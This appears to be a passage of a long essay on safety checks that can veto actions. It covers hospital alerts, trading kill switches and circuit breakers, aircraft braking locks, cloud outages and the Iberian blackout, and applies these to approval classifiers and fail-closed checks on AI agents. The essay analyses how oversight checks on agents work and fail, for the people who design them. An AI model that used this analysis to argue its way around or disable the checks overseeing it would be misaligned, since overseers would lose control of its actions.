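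Those comparisons show that people comply more often with a block than with a warning, but none measured adverse events, so they don't show that patients are safer. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies of mostly interruptive alerts, also found benefits almost everywhere. It mentions two exceptions, the Pennsylvania trial and an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics after heart surgery. Infections rose after that alert was introduced. Both interventions discouraged treatment that some patients needed.

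Hard stops can also corrupt the information that a check depends on. In one study in the Powers review, doctors avoided a form because of its hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered a block. In a third, many doctors completed a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even if their answers contradicted each other. A hospital that relied on such records could wrongly conclude that the check was working well. Three of the ten studies that reported users' experiences found poor acceptance. Hospitals with better results credited involving users in the design and responding quickly to complaints, and one suggested that users accepted hard stops because they were rare.

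### Reducing alarms without missing emergencies

At Boston Medical Center, Whalen and colleagues (2014) cut audible alarms by 89% on a telemetry unit, where staff monitor the hearts of patients who are not in intensive care. The old settings produced many low-level warnings that stopped by themselves. The team silenced some alarms and raised others to the crisis level, at which they keep sounding until a nurse responds. The team found no emergency that staff had missed because of the change.

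This shows that a hospital can remove most of its alarms without obvious harm. But emergencies are rare, so a month without a missed one is weak evidence that a new setting is safe. The intensive care units in San Francisco had only six patients with a sustained ventricular tachycardia in a month. A setting that missed one such patient in ten would still have about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing none of the six. To tell whether the setting was safe, a hospital would need to monitor it for much longer or test it on recordings of past emergencies.

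Hospitals don't always agree on which alarms to remove. A Boston hospital raised the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm to the crisis level so that nurses would see it. Drew and colleagues object that this rhythm needs no treatment, and their hospital turned the alarm into a silent message. That change removes more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total. Reducing the noise substantially takes many such decisions, and each needs clinical evidence.

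A short delay before an alarm sounds could prevent more alarms. In a newborn unit in Kenya, 87% of the 565,413 alarms from oxygen monitors lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. But the right delay depends on the danger. In San Francisco, waiting 10 seconds would have removed 85% of the correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed 93%, but the remaining 12 alarms were all for cardiac arrests, and staff would have learned of each one 30 seconds late.

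It may be better not to monitor some patients at all. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients with chest pain, whose monitors averaged 4.7 alarms an hour but changed the treatment of only 0.2% of them. Removing these patients' monitors would spare nurses the alarms without making any other patient's monitor less sensitive.

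Another approach is to put a person between the monitors and the nurses. The Cleveland Clinic has technicians in a separate building who watch patients' heart signals and notify staff of problems. They gave accurate, early notice in 79% of the cases where an emergency team was called, according to *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring*. But about 42% of their notifications were still about loose leads and other interruptions in the signal. Some of these were useful, since a monitor with a loose lead cannot detect an emergency.

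Reducing the number of alarms does not automatically restore staff's attention to them. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, new settings cut the targeted alarms in an intensive care unit by 24%, and the nurses received training, but their attitudes to alarms and their habits did not improve. Perhaps 24% was too small a drop to notice, or perhaps people who have learned to distrust an alarm need a period of accurate alarms before they trust it again.

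New technology has not solved the problem either. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a recent review, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and in some cases staff had deliberately turned alarms off. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes newer ideas for prescribing software, including machine learning that suppresses alerts based on each doctor's past responses. These ideas have proved feasible at single hospitals. With learned suppression, however, a doctor who wrongly dismisses a serious warning several times may stop receiving it.

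### What carries over to AI agents?

If a nurse ignores an alarm, the patient's treatment continues as before, but if a user ignores an agent's approval request, the veto stays in place and the action doesn't run. Overloaded users tend to approve requests, whereas an overloaded nurse can put off responding. The studies of response times are therefore more relevant to how long requests wait than to how carefully people read them.

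Overriding a prescribing warning is more like approving an agent's action, since in both cases one click lets something potentially harmful go ahead. But the doctor wrote the order and has usually examined the patient, while the user is judging a command that a model wrote. So even if two-thirds of doctors' overrides are appropriate, we can't infer how many careless approvals of agent actions are appropriate.

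Some hospital remedies would work better for AI agents than others. Patient monitors could use evidence they already record, and a classifier could check whether a branch contains unmerged work before escalating its deletion. Hospitals can stop repeating a reminder that a doctor has already considered for the same patient. An agent's harness could do the same for an approved command, but only if it checks that nothing relevant has changed, because a script's contents can change while its name stays the same. Delays would help agents much less. Many hospital alarms end because the patient's readings return to normal, but a mistaken deletion is just as harmful ten seconds later.

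The Pennsylvania trial is the closest match to a veto on an agent's actions, and its design may be more useful than its numbers. A company could randomly assign a new check to half of its agents' sessions and compare the results. To detect problems like those the ethics board found, it would also have to follow up on blocked actions and record which ones somebody later had to carry out by hand, how late they were, and what harm the delay caused.

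## What have financial markets found out about kill switches and trading halts?

Trading programs act in fractions of a second, so financial firms and exchanges need controls that can stop them without waiting for a person. Regulators investigate large failures and publish their findings, so these controls have a longer public record than controls on AI agents. The failures include cases where nothing stopped a faulty program in time and cases where many stops took effect at once and themselves caused harm.

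### From a single order to the whole market

| Control | Who applies it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Order limit | Trading firm, broker or exchange | Sets the largest size, value or price difference that an order may have |
| Soft block | Trading firm | Warns about an order over a limit, but the trader may override the warning |
| Hard block | Trading firm, broker or exchange | Rejects the order, and the trader cannot override it |
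| Kill switch | Trading firm, broker or exchange | Cancels the open orders of a program or a whole firm and blocks new ones |
| Single-share pause | Exchanges | Stops everyone from trading one share for a few minutes |
| Market-wide halt | Exchanges | Stops everyone from trading any share |

The controls lower in the table affect more people who have done nothing wrong. A hard block inconveniences one trader, but a market-wide halt also stops a pension fund that needs to sell shares that day.

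American exchanges pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves too quickly. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) describes two versions of the rule. From June 2010, a move of more than 10% from the highest or lowest price of the previous five minutes triggered a pause. From April 2013, exchanges gradually switched to a limit of 5% above or below the average price over five minutes. Nasdaq had 400 pauses in almost three years under the first version and 1,113 in about 15 months under the second, about six times as many per month.

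Market-wide halts, also called circuit breakers, date from the crash of October 1987. They are now triggered by falls in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that falls of 7% and 13% from the previous day's close each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

None of these controls reverses a trade that has already happened. An order is an offer to buy or sell. Once somebody accepts it, the firm has a position, meaning shares it owns or owes, and cancelling other orders does not close it. Suppose a faulty program has bought 1 million shares at $20 and has orders open for 3 million more. A kill switch cancels the open orders, but the firm still owns $20 million of shares it never wanted. If the price drops to $18 before the firm can sell them, it loses $2 million, and selling in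 a hurry may push the price down further.

A kill switch can also increase the risk from a position. If the program had already placed orders to sell the million shares, the switch would cancel those too. Somebody would then have to decide how to sell the shares while the program that normally does this is off.

### What regulators require

In the United States, brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out its main requirements. A broker must have:

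- controls that prevent orders from exceeding credit or capital limits fixed in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole;
- controls that prevent mistaken orders, including duplicates and orders of an unreasonable size or price;
- a written description of its controls, a review of them at least once a year, and an annual certificate from its chief executive that they comply.

The rule does not mention kill switches, but RTS 6, the European Union's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, requires one. A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any exchange it is connected to. It must also limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends, and its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Because the kill switch has to cover only unexecuted orders, a firm can comply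 fully and still be left with a ruinous position from orders already executed.

The American rule, Rule 15c3-5, may soon change slightly. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611, which protects the best prices displayed on one exchange from being bypassed by trades on another. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) lists Rule 15c3-5 among the rules that would need conforming amendments. These adjust a rule's wording to match a change made elsewhere, so the proposal does not aim to rewrite the requirements for order limits.

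### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it was installing new software on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

The eighth server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched that code on. The old code originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the system and did not retest the old code. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August 2012, it kept sending orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

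Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned an error in the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. This differs from alert fatigue in hospitals, where nurses know they are supposed to respond, because no procedure at Knight required anyone to monitor the e-mails.

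The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies without owning them, so it would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their combined value.

Most of Knight's controls examined orders before they reached the faulty servers, and none compared the orders leaving those servers with the orders going in. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any automatic block. At the average rate that morning, about $148 million a minute, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, raised no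 alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the servers were still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and customers' orders began to activate the old code on those servers too. Knight could have disconnected all eight servers without understanding the fault, though this would have interrupted customers' trading. Assuming positions grew at a steady rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have left Knight with about $740 million of unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion.

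The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented this. The hospital studies give some reason to doubt that a second person would have noticed the mistake, but a program can reliably compare the software on eight servers. Knight had also missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used leftover test data to generate real prices, and it fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

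### Citigroup: 711 warnings and no limit on the total

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based subsidiary meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but an input mistake created one worth $444 billion. Two British regulators fined the firm. One of them, the FCA (2024), reports that the firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) puts the amount let through at $196 billion.

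The order produced 711 alerts, 65 of them hard blocks and 646 soft blocks, all listed together in a pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader could override the soft blocks without scrolling down, and did so. Reading every line would have taken 40 screens and, at two seconds a line, about 24 minutes. The most important fact, that the basket was over 7,000 times too large, was spread across hundreds of separate warnings.

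Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk for the same kind of trading did. The firm had a limit of $2 billion on each share within a basket, but 95 orders just below that limit add up to about $189 billion. Citigroup later reduced the limit to $250 million, which makes a repeat less likely. However, a limit on each item cannot replace a limit on the total, because enough small orders can still add up to a disastrously large one.

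Two teams were supposed to catch such mistakes after the orders went through. One team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The other team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount, and some European share indices had dropped for a few minutes.

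That was still less than 1% of what the algorithm had received, because it was designed to sell the basket in portions over the rest of the day. The slow pace limited the damage more than any of the alerts did, although it was not a safety check. It gave a person time to notice the mistake while most of it could still be reversed.

An earlier incident at Citigroup shows how a correct block can do harm by separating two actions that belong together. In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank. Citigroup was to buy and sell that number at the same closing price, so the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction was over.

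The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. If the exchange's limit had stopped both orders for good, the client would only have had to wait. Citigroup lost the money because staff released only one of the orders, and the monitoring system did not show that the two were linked.

### 6 May 2010: when the buyers paused together

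Knight needed to stop sooner. On 6 May 2010, many trading firms did stop promptly, and this made things worse. American share prices had already fallen that day when they dropped by another 5% or so within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the American futures regulator prepared with the SEC, the decline accelerated after a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. (A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.)

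Share trading depends heavily on market makers, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell. Many of their programs pause automatically after a sudden price move so that staff can find out what is happening. Pausing is sensible because the prices might come from faulty data, or the firm might be close to its own risk limits. Exchanges might also cancel some of the trades afterwards, leaving the firm with only one of two trades that were meant to balance each other.

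The same price fall led many firms to pause trading at about the same time. Some resumed with worse prices or smaller quantities, and others withdrew altogether. Sell orders were then matched with whatever offers to buy remained, including some at one cent a share that nobody had expected to be accepted. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, were made at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled them.

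A different kind of halt seems to have helped the futures market. The main S&P 500 futures contract fell its last six points in five milliseconds, as about 400 contracts traded through stop orders, which turn into sales when the price falls to a chosen level. The Chicago futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. The contract reopened slightly higher, at 1056.75, and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

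One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since the selling might have been about to run out anyway. A plausible reason this pause helped and the others did harm is that the exchange stopped both buyers and sellers while still accepting new orders. When the market makers paused, they withdrew their offers to buy while other people kept selling.

### 24 August 2015: funds without prices

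After 2010, exchanges had rules to pause trading in individual shares, but these pauses caused trouble for exchange-traded funds. Such a fund holds a basket of shares, and investors trade shares in the fund throughout the day. Dealers keep the fund's price close to the value of the basket. If the price falls below that value, they buy the fund and sell the shares it holds, and if it rises above, they do the opposite. To do this, they need up-to-date prices for those shares to know what the fund is worth, and they must be able to trade them.

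On the morning of 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in Asia, safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds from starting to trade when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Fund prices then fell rapidly and set off trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. There were 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of funds.

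Many funds were halted repeatedly. Of the 462 funds in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), 90 were halted at least once. Fifty of these were halted more than four times, and one was halted 11 times. The price limits apply to rises as well as falls, so a fund that has dropped far below the value of its holdings can also trigger a halt as it recovers. ICI, the trade body for American funds, pointed out that the rules did not require exchanges to reopen a halted security in the same way, and argued that this lack of coordination may have added to the volatility.

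Three funds that track the S&P 500 allow a closer comparison. The spread, which is the difference between the best price to buy and the best price to sell, widens when dealers are uncertain or unwilling to trade. Two of the funds had better trading conditions that morning, and their spreads were about six times as wide as on the following days. The iShares fund was halted twice, and between the halts its spread rose to more than 250 times the usual width. Spreads on S&P 500 futures widened by only about 50% over the same period, so the index itself was not that hard to value.

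This example covers one fund on one morning, and whatever set off the first halt may also have widened the spread. Across all the funds, halts were most common among the least traded, which tend to have wide spreads on any turbulent day. Missing share prices cannot explain all of the disorder either, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although the shares on Nasdaq had opened on time. The evidence supports the view that halts impeded the pricing of funds, but it is not enough to determine how much of the disorder they caused.

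### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016, after a turbulent year. A fall of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% ended it for the day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the two days when the breaker halted the market, 4 and 7 January. On both days, the market fell to the 7% threshold within minutes of reopening and closed. The authorities suspended the breaker after four days of trading.

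Many traders believed that the halts had brought on the price falls they were meant to prevent, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen, comparing the same market with and without a breaker.

1. During a halt, investors cannot sell, whatever news arrives. Holding shares through a halt is therefore riskier than holding them while the market is open.
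2. As prices approach the threshold, a halt becomes more likely, so some investors sell in order not to be caught by it.
3. Other people will buy those shares only at a lower price, because they face the same risk.
4. The lower price is closer to the threshold, which gives the remaining investors more reason to sell.

In the model, the circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and further falls more likely than rises. According to an earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), the breaker raises the chance that the market will reach the threshold.

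The published paper also tests the predictions on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached the nearest threshold, and volatility rose faster the closer the market came. This agrees with the model, but markets only approach a threshold on bad days, when volatility would be high even without a breaker. The American breaker halted trading on only four days in that period, all in March 2020, so much of the evidence from close to the threshold probably comes from a single crisis. The paper's title is also more one-sided than its conclusion, which is that a breaker can either raise or lower investors' overall welfare.

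The model helps explain why the Chinese breaker did so badly. If a market's daily movements follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%, a 5% fall is so rare that investors can ignore the breaker. If the standard deviation is 2.5%, a fall of at least 5% happens on about 2% of days, or roughly once every two months. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution implies, so these calculations understate the risk in both cases, but the same threshold can clearly be harmless in one market and a constant worry in another. Hui Chen, one of the economists, told Vereckey that China should have a wider limit than the United States because its market is normally more volatile.

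The Chinese thresholds were also very close together. After a first halt at 5%, a further fall of only two percentage points would leave investors unable to sell for the rest of the day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second triggers only another 15-minute halt.

### Evidence that halts help

Hautsch and Horvath ran the fairest test of short pauses, examining 1,513 of them on Nasdaq. Pauses happen when prices are already moving violently, so comparing them with ordinary trading would make any pause look harmful. Hautsch and Horvath instead compared them with similar price moves in the same shares before the pause rule took effect in June 2010.

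Pauses tended to end a run of rising or falling prices. Traders placed orders against the trend during the pause, and those orders helped predict the price afterwards. Some traders began doing this before the pause, apparently because they knew that trading would stop if the price kept moving against them. This is nearly the opposite of the magnet effect. But pauses did not calm the market, as volatility was higher both before a pause and for up to half an hour afterwards. Spreads were also wider, so trading cost more.

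These results suggest that a pause helps people find the right price but makes trading disorderly for half an hour. Traders revised their orders soon after a pause began, so having the rule seems to matter more than the length of each pause. That fits the five-second pause of 2010, which would have been useless if traders had needed time to read the news and think.

Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, concluded that suspending a share may not improve trading in that share but does limit the spread of poor trading conditions to other shares when the market is falling. This seems to contradict the events of August 2015. The difference may be due to how many securities stopped at once and whether anyone needed their prices to value something else.

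Theory does not settle the matter either. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models investors who sell only because they fear that it will be hard to sell later, as depositors do in a bank run. A well-calibrated breaker can prevent this by curbing the excess trading. The model of Chen and colleagues also starts from investors' fear of being unable to sell. Whether a breaker eases or worsens that fear depends largely on where the threshold is.

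Opinions differ on whether the four American trading halts of March 2020 helped. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body whose members run such halts, published research that found them effective. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, as the magnet effect predicts. It also quoted the New York Stock Exchange's observation that on three of the four days the market then stayed near the 7% level for most of the day. On the fourth, it later fell almost twice as far. Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had been malfunctioning before the halts and thought it would probably have been fine without them. Four cases cannot settle the question, because nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without the halts.

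### Stops that are safe alone and unsafe together

A pause protects a market maker from trading on bad data, and other firms can still buy while it is paused. Pauses become dangerous when many firms use similar triggers. Suppose that each of five market makers is paused during 1% of trading minutes. If the pauses are independent, all five will be absent in the same minute about once in 100,000 years. If they all react to the same price fall, they will be absent together for about four minutes a day. A firm cannot detect this difference by testing its own pause, because its program behaves identically in both cases. Electricity grids have the same problem when power stations disconnect to protect themselves.

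Pausing trading in a single share is similarly safe as long as few other prices depend on it. Once hundreds of shares are paused, nobody can value the funds that hold them, and the funds start to halt too. A size limit on one order is safe if the order stands alone, but it can do damage if it blocks a sale but not the matching purchase.

A market-wide halt avoids some of these problems because it stops buyers and sellers at the same moment. But everyone can see it coming and may rush to trade before it starts. This makes the halt unsafe if ordinary bad news can push the market to the threshold, though it is reasonably safe if the market seldom gets close.

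Knight had no kill switch, but one there would have been of the safest kind. It would have stopped only one firm, whose customers could have gone to other brokers, while every minute of delay was adding to the loss. At worst, a needless stop would have lost Knight a morning's business.

A company that runs many AI agents has both kinds of stop. Halting one agent that is deleting the wrong branches is like disconnecting Knight. But if all the agents depend on one classifier that fails closed, an outage at the classifier's provider stops them all at once. Most will only finish late, but one may have removed records from an old system without yet writing them to the new one, and another may have been about to cancel a leaked password.

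## When is refusing more dangerous than acting?

Refusing is more dangerous than acting when the expected harm of doing nothing exceeds that of the action. This is unusual for an AI agent, because most of its actions can wait. But designers have to decide in advance which is more dangerous when a safety check breaks.

The rule for how suspicious a reviewer should be also covers a broken check. A check that returns no verdict gives no evidence either way, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1. Failing closed is then better than failing open if

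harm of a missed danger / harm of a false block > (1 − *r*)/*r*,

where *r* is the fraction of dangerous actions among those that the remaining checks let through. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and no other check is working, a missed danger has to be more than 999 times as harmful as a false block. If one other check still works, with the 2% false-block rate and 20% miss rate of the earlier examples, the figure rises to about 4,900, because that check has already removed most of the dangerous actions. Deleting a production database could meet either condition, but editing a draft could not.

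### When waiting does harm

Suppose an agent discovers at 8 pm that somebody has published a company password by mistake, and its request to cancel the password needs approval from an engineer who starts work at 8 am. If the chance that a stranger misuses the password is 5% in each hour, the chance of misuse over the 12 hours is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A safety check that covers only what the cancellation might break leaves out this risk of waiting.

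Refusal can also stop an agent halfway through a task, leaving the system worse off than if the agent had finished or never started. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. It first makes the old database read-only, so that no order arrives during the copying, and then points the shop's website at the new one. A check allows the first step but blocks the second because that step changes a production setting. The shop now cannot take orders. At 200 orders an hour, it would lose 2,000 orders during a ten-hour wait for approval.

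A check that reviews each command separately cannot prevent this. The check would have to review both steps before the first one runs, and approve a way to undo the first step in case the second fails. Undoing it needs its own approval because making the old database writable again is also a change to production, which the same check might block.

Some refusals mainly hurt people who never asked the agent for anything. For example, an agent may renew the certificates that let browsers trust a company's websites. These expire on a fixed date, so if a safety check blocks the renewal, customers will eventually see security warnings instead of the site. Similarly, the Waymo taxis that waited for confirmation in San Francisco held up other drivers.

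If a classifier that all the agents share fails closed, no agent can take over the others' work or repair the classifier. Even restarting it is an action that needs the classifier's approval.

### Lufthansa flight 2904: a safety lock on a wet runway

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. The Airbus A320 hit an earth bank and caught fire, and two of the 70 people on board died.

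An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust and spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Some of these systems are deadly in the air. In 1991 a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and the crash killed all 223 people on board. The A320's software therefore kept its braking systems locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed:

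- reverse thrust needed a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each of the two main landing-gear legs;
- the spoilers needed either that load on both legs or wheels turning at about 72 knots;
- the wheel brakes also needed the wheels to reach that speed.

The pilots expected a crosswind and landed with the aircraft tilted, so the right wheels touched first. On the wet surface, the wheels slid and did not spin fast enough. The left wheels came down about nine seconds later, after the aircraft had passed the middle of the 2,800-metre runway. The pilots could not override the lock, so the spoilers and reverse thrust started to work only then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more.

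The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the bad weather, but also found that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its braking systems. The aircraft landed fast with a tailwind, so the delay was not the only reason it failed to stop.

The sensor conditions were sensible, but they failed together because the rain and wind that made hard braking necessary also prevented the sensors from confirming the landing. A company could create the same problem by allowing an agent to restore a backup only if the monitoring system is healthy, the latest tests pass and the engineer on duty agrees. These conditions are easy to meet on an ordinary day. During a serious outage, the monitoring may be down, the tests will probably fail and the engineer may be too busy to answer, so the agent cannot restore the backup when the company most needs it.

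### Google and Cloudflare: when a broken check stops the traffic

Two large internet outages in 2025 began in software that checks requests. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report on the first. Requests to Google Cloud pass through Service Control, which checks that each one is authorised, complies with policy and stays within the customer's usage quota. On 29 May 2025 Google added code for extra quota checks. That code did not run until 12 June, when somebody entered a policy with blank fields. The policy reached every region within seconds, the new code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

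Requests that depended on Service Control returned errors because it wasn't running, not because it had flagged any of them as dangerous. In effect the check failed closed, although Google does not describe this as a deliberate choice.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and took 40 minutes to switch off the faulty code everywhere. One of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because all the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they read from. GitLab, a software company that depends on Google Cloud, was affected for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Google's status page was also down, which delayed the company's first public notice by about an hour.

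Google's main remedy is to separate the parts of Service Control and make them fail open. This is easy to justify for quotas, since the worst likely result is that some customers temporarily exceed their limits. If an authorisation check failed open, however, strangers might be able to read customers' data, which would be worse than an outage. Google's report does not specify which checks the change will cover, but separating them at least lets Google set each one individually.

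The second outage, on 18 November 2025, shows that one fault can cause several kinds of failure at once. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to database permissions put duplicate entries into a file that the scoring software reads. The file then exceeded a limit of 200 entries and the software failed. The effect on each customer depended on their set-up.

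| Customer's set-up | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|
| New version of Cloudflare's traffic software | Error pages for requests that depended on bot scoring |
| Old version, with rules that block bots | Large numbers of false blocks |
| Old version, no rules that use the score | None |

The old version kept running and gave every request a score of zero. The customers' rules treated a zero as a sign of a bot, so they blocked ordinary visitors even though the system appeared to fail open. A designer who wants a check to fail open therefore has to know how every later check will handle its default answer.

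Other Cloudflare products failed differently. Its login service for companies' internal applications showed an error page to people who could not log in and let none of them reach the applications, which is the right way for a login check to fail. Its e-mail filter lost one source of information about senders and kept running. It detected spam less accurately, but this had no critical effect on customers.

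The main traffic recovered after about three hours. Cloudflare acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025) that its own checks caused part of the delay. Security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed, and many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare bot test that was also down. The company had a second outage on 5 December, after it changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. The outage affected 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes.

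By May 2026 Cloudflare had changed its checks so that one that receives a configuration it cannot read keeps using the last good one, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is no usable old configuration, the check fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none, and bot scoring now fails open.

Using the last good configuration when an update is unreadable works well for a bot detector, because yesterday's version is nearly as accurate as today's. It is riskier for permissions, because an agent could keep access to customer records that the update would have withdrawn. If the update would have granted new access, the agent only has to wait for it. A company could therefore use old permissions for a while but send withdrawals by a separate route.

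### The Iberian blackout: protection that spread the failure

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The official investigation panel of 49 experts found no single cause. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists poor voltage control, power oscillations, rapid drops in output and generator disconnections among many interacting factors.

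The disconnections are the part that resembles a stack of vetoes. Generators have protective devices that disconnect them when the voltage is too high, because high voltage can damage equipment. But many generators also hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When such a generator disconnects, the voltage rises for all the others. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, gives three main waves:

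| Time | Generation lost | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |

Two seconds after the last wave began, the peninsula started to fall out of sync with the rest of Europe's grid. Emergency plans that automatically cut off some customers worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, but a runaway rise in voltage caused this collapse.

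Some generators disconnected too readily. The panel found that some overvoltage settings were below the limits in the applicable rules, and that some devices acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. The rules also left little margin, because Spain allowed its main network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage.

It is unclear how much bad settings contributed to the cascade. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the panel could not establish what caused most of the disconnections in the 928 MW wave. The panel also found in simulations that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have stopped the cascade, so better voltage control might have prevented it whatever the settings.

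Safety limits can shut down a whole group of agents if stopping one adds to the load on the rest. Suppose ten agents share 950 customer requests an hour, and each has a safety limit that stops it above 100. Each normally handles 95. If one agent stops for an unrelated reason, the other nine get about 106 each, exceed their limits and stop too. No requests are then answered, even though every limit worked correctly.

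The panel wants grid operators to verify the protection settings and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, before such problems can contribute to a blackout. It also wants small solar installations to stay connected through short periods of high voltage. It did not recommend removing the protection. For the ten agents, the equivalent would be a limit that takes effect only after several minutes above 100, with new requests diverted in the meantime.

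### A service that gives no answer without a record

Most companies want a record of what their agents were allowed to do, and a check can refuse an action when that record can't be written. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured the drawbacks of this approach in Oathpost, a service that an agent's software queries before each tool call. Oathpost writes its decision to a database and answers only after the database confirms that the record is on disk. If it can't write the record, it returns an error instead of a decision.

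Each customer's records form a hash chain, in which every record contains a fingerprint of the one before, so later changes are detectable. But a chain that has lost its newest records still looks intact, so Shaw compared the chain with a separate list, kept on the agent's side, of every answer the service had given.

Shaw did 70 runs, five for each of 13 kinds of fault and five with no fault. The faults included crashing or freezing the database, cutting the network to it, filling its storage and killing the decision service. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and none of those decisions was missing from the records. To check that the comparison could detect a loss, Shaw also crashed a database that confirmed records before they were on disk. Seven decisions disappeared across five runs, and every chain still passed its integrity check.

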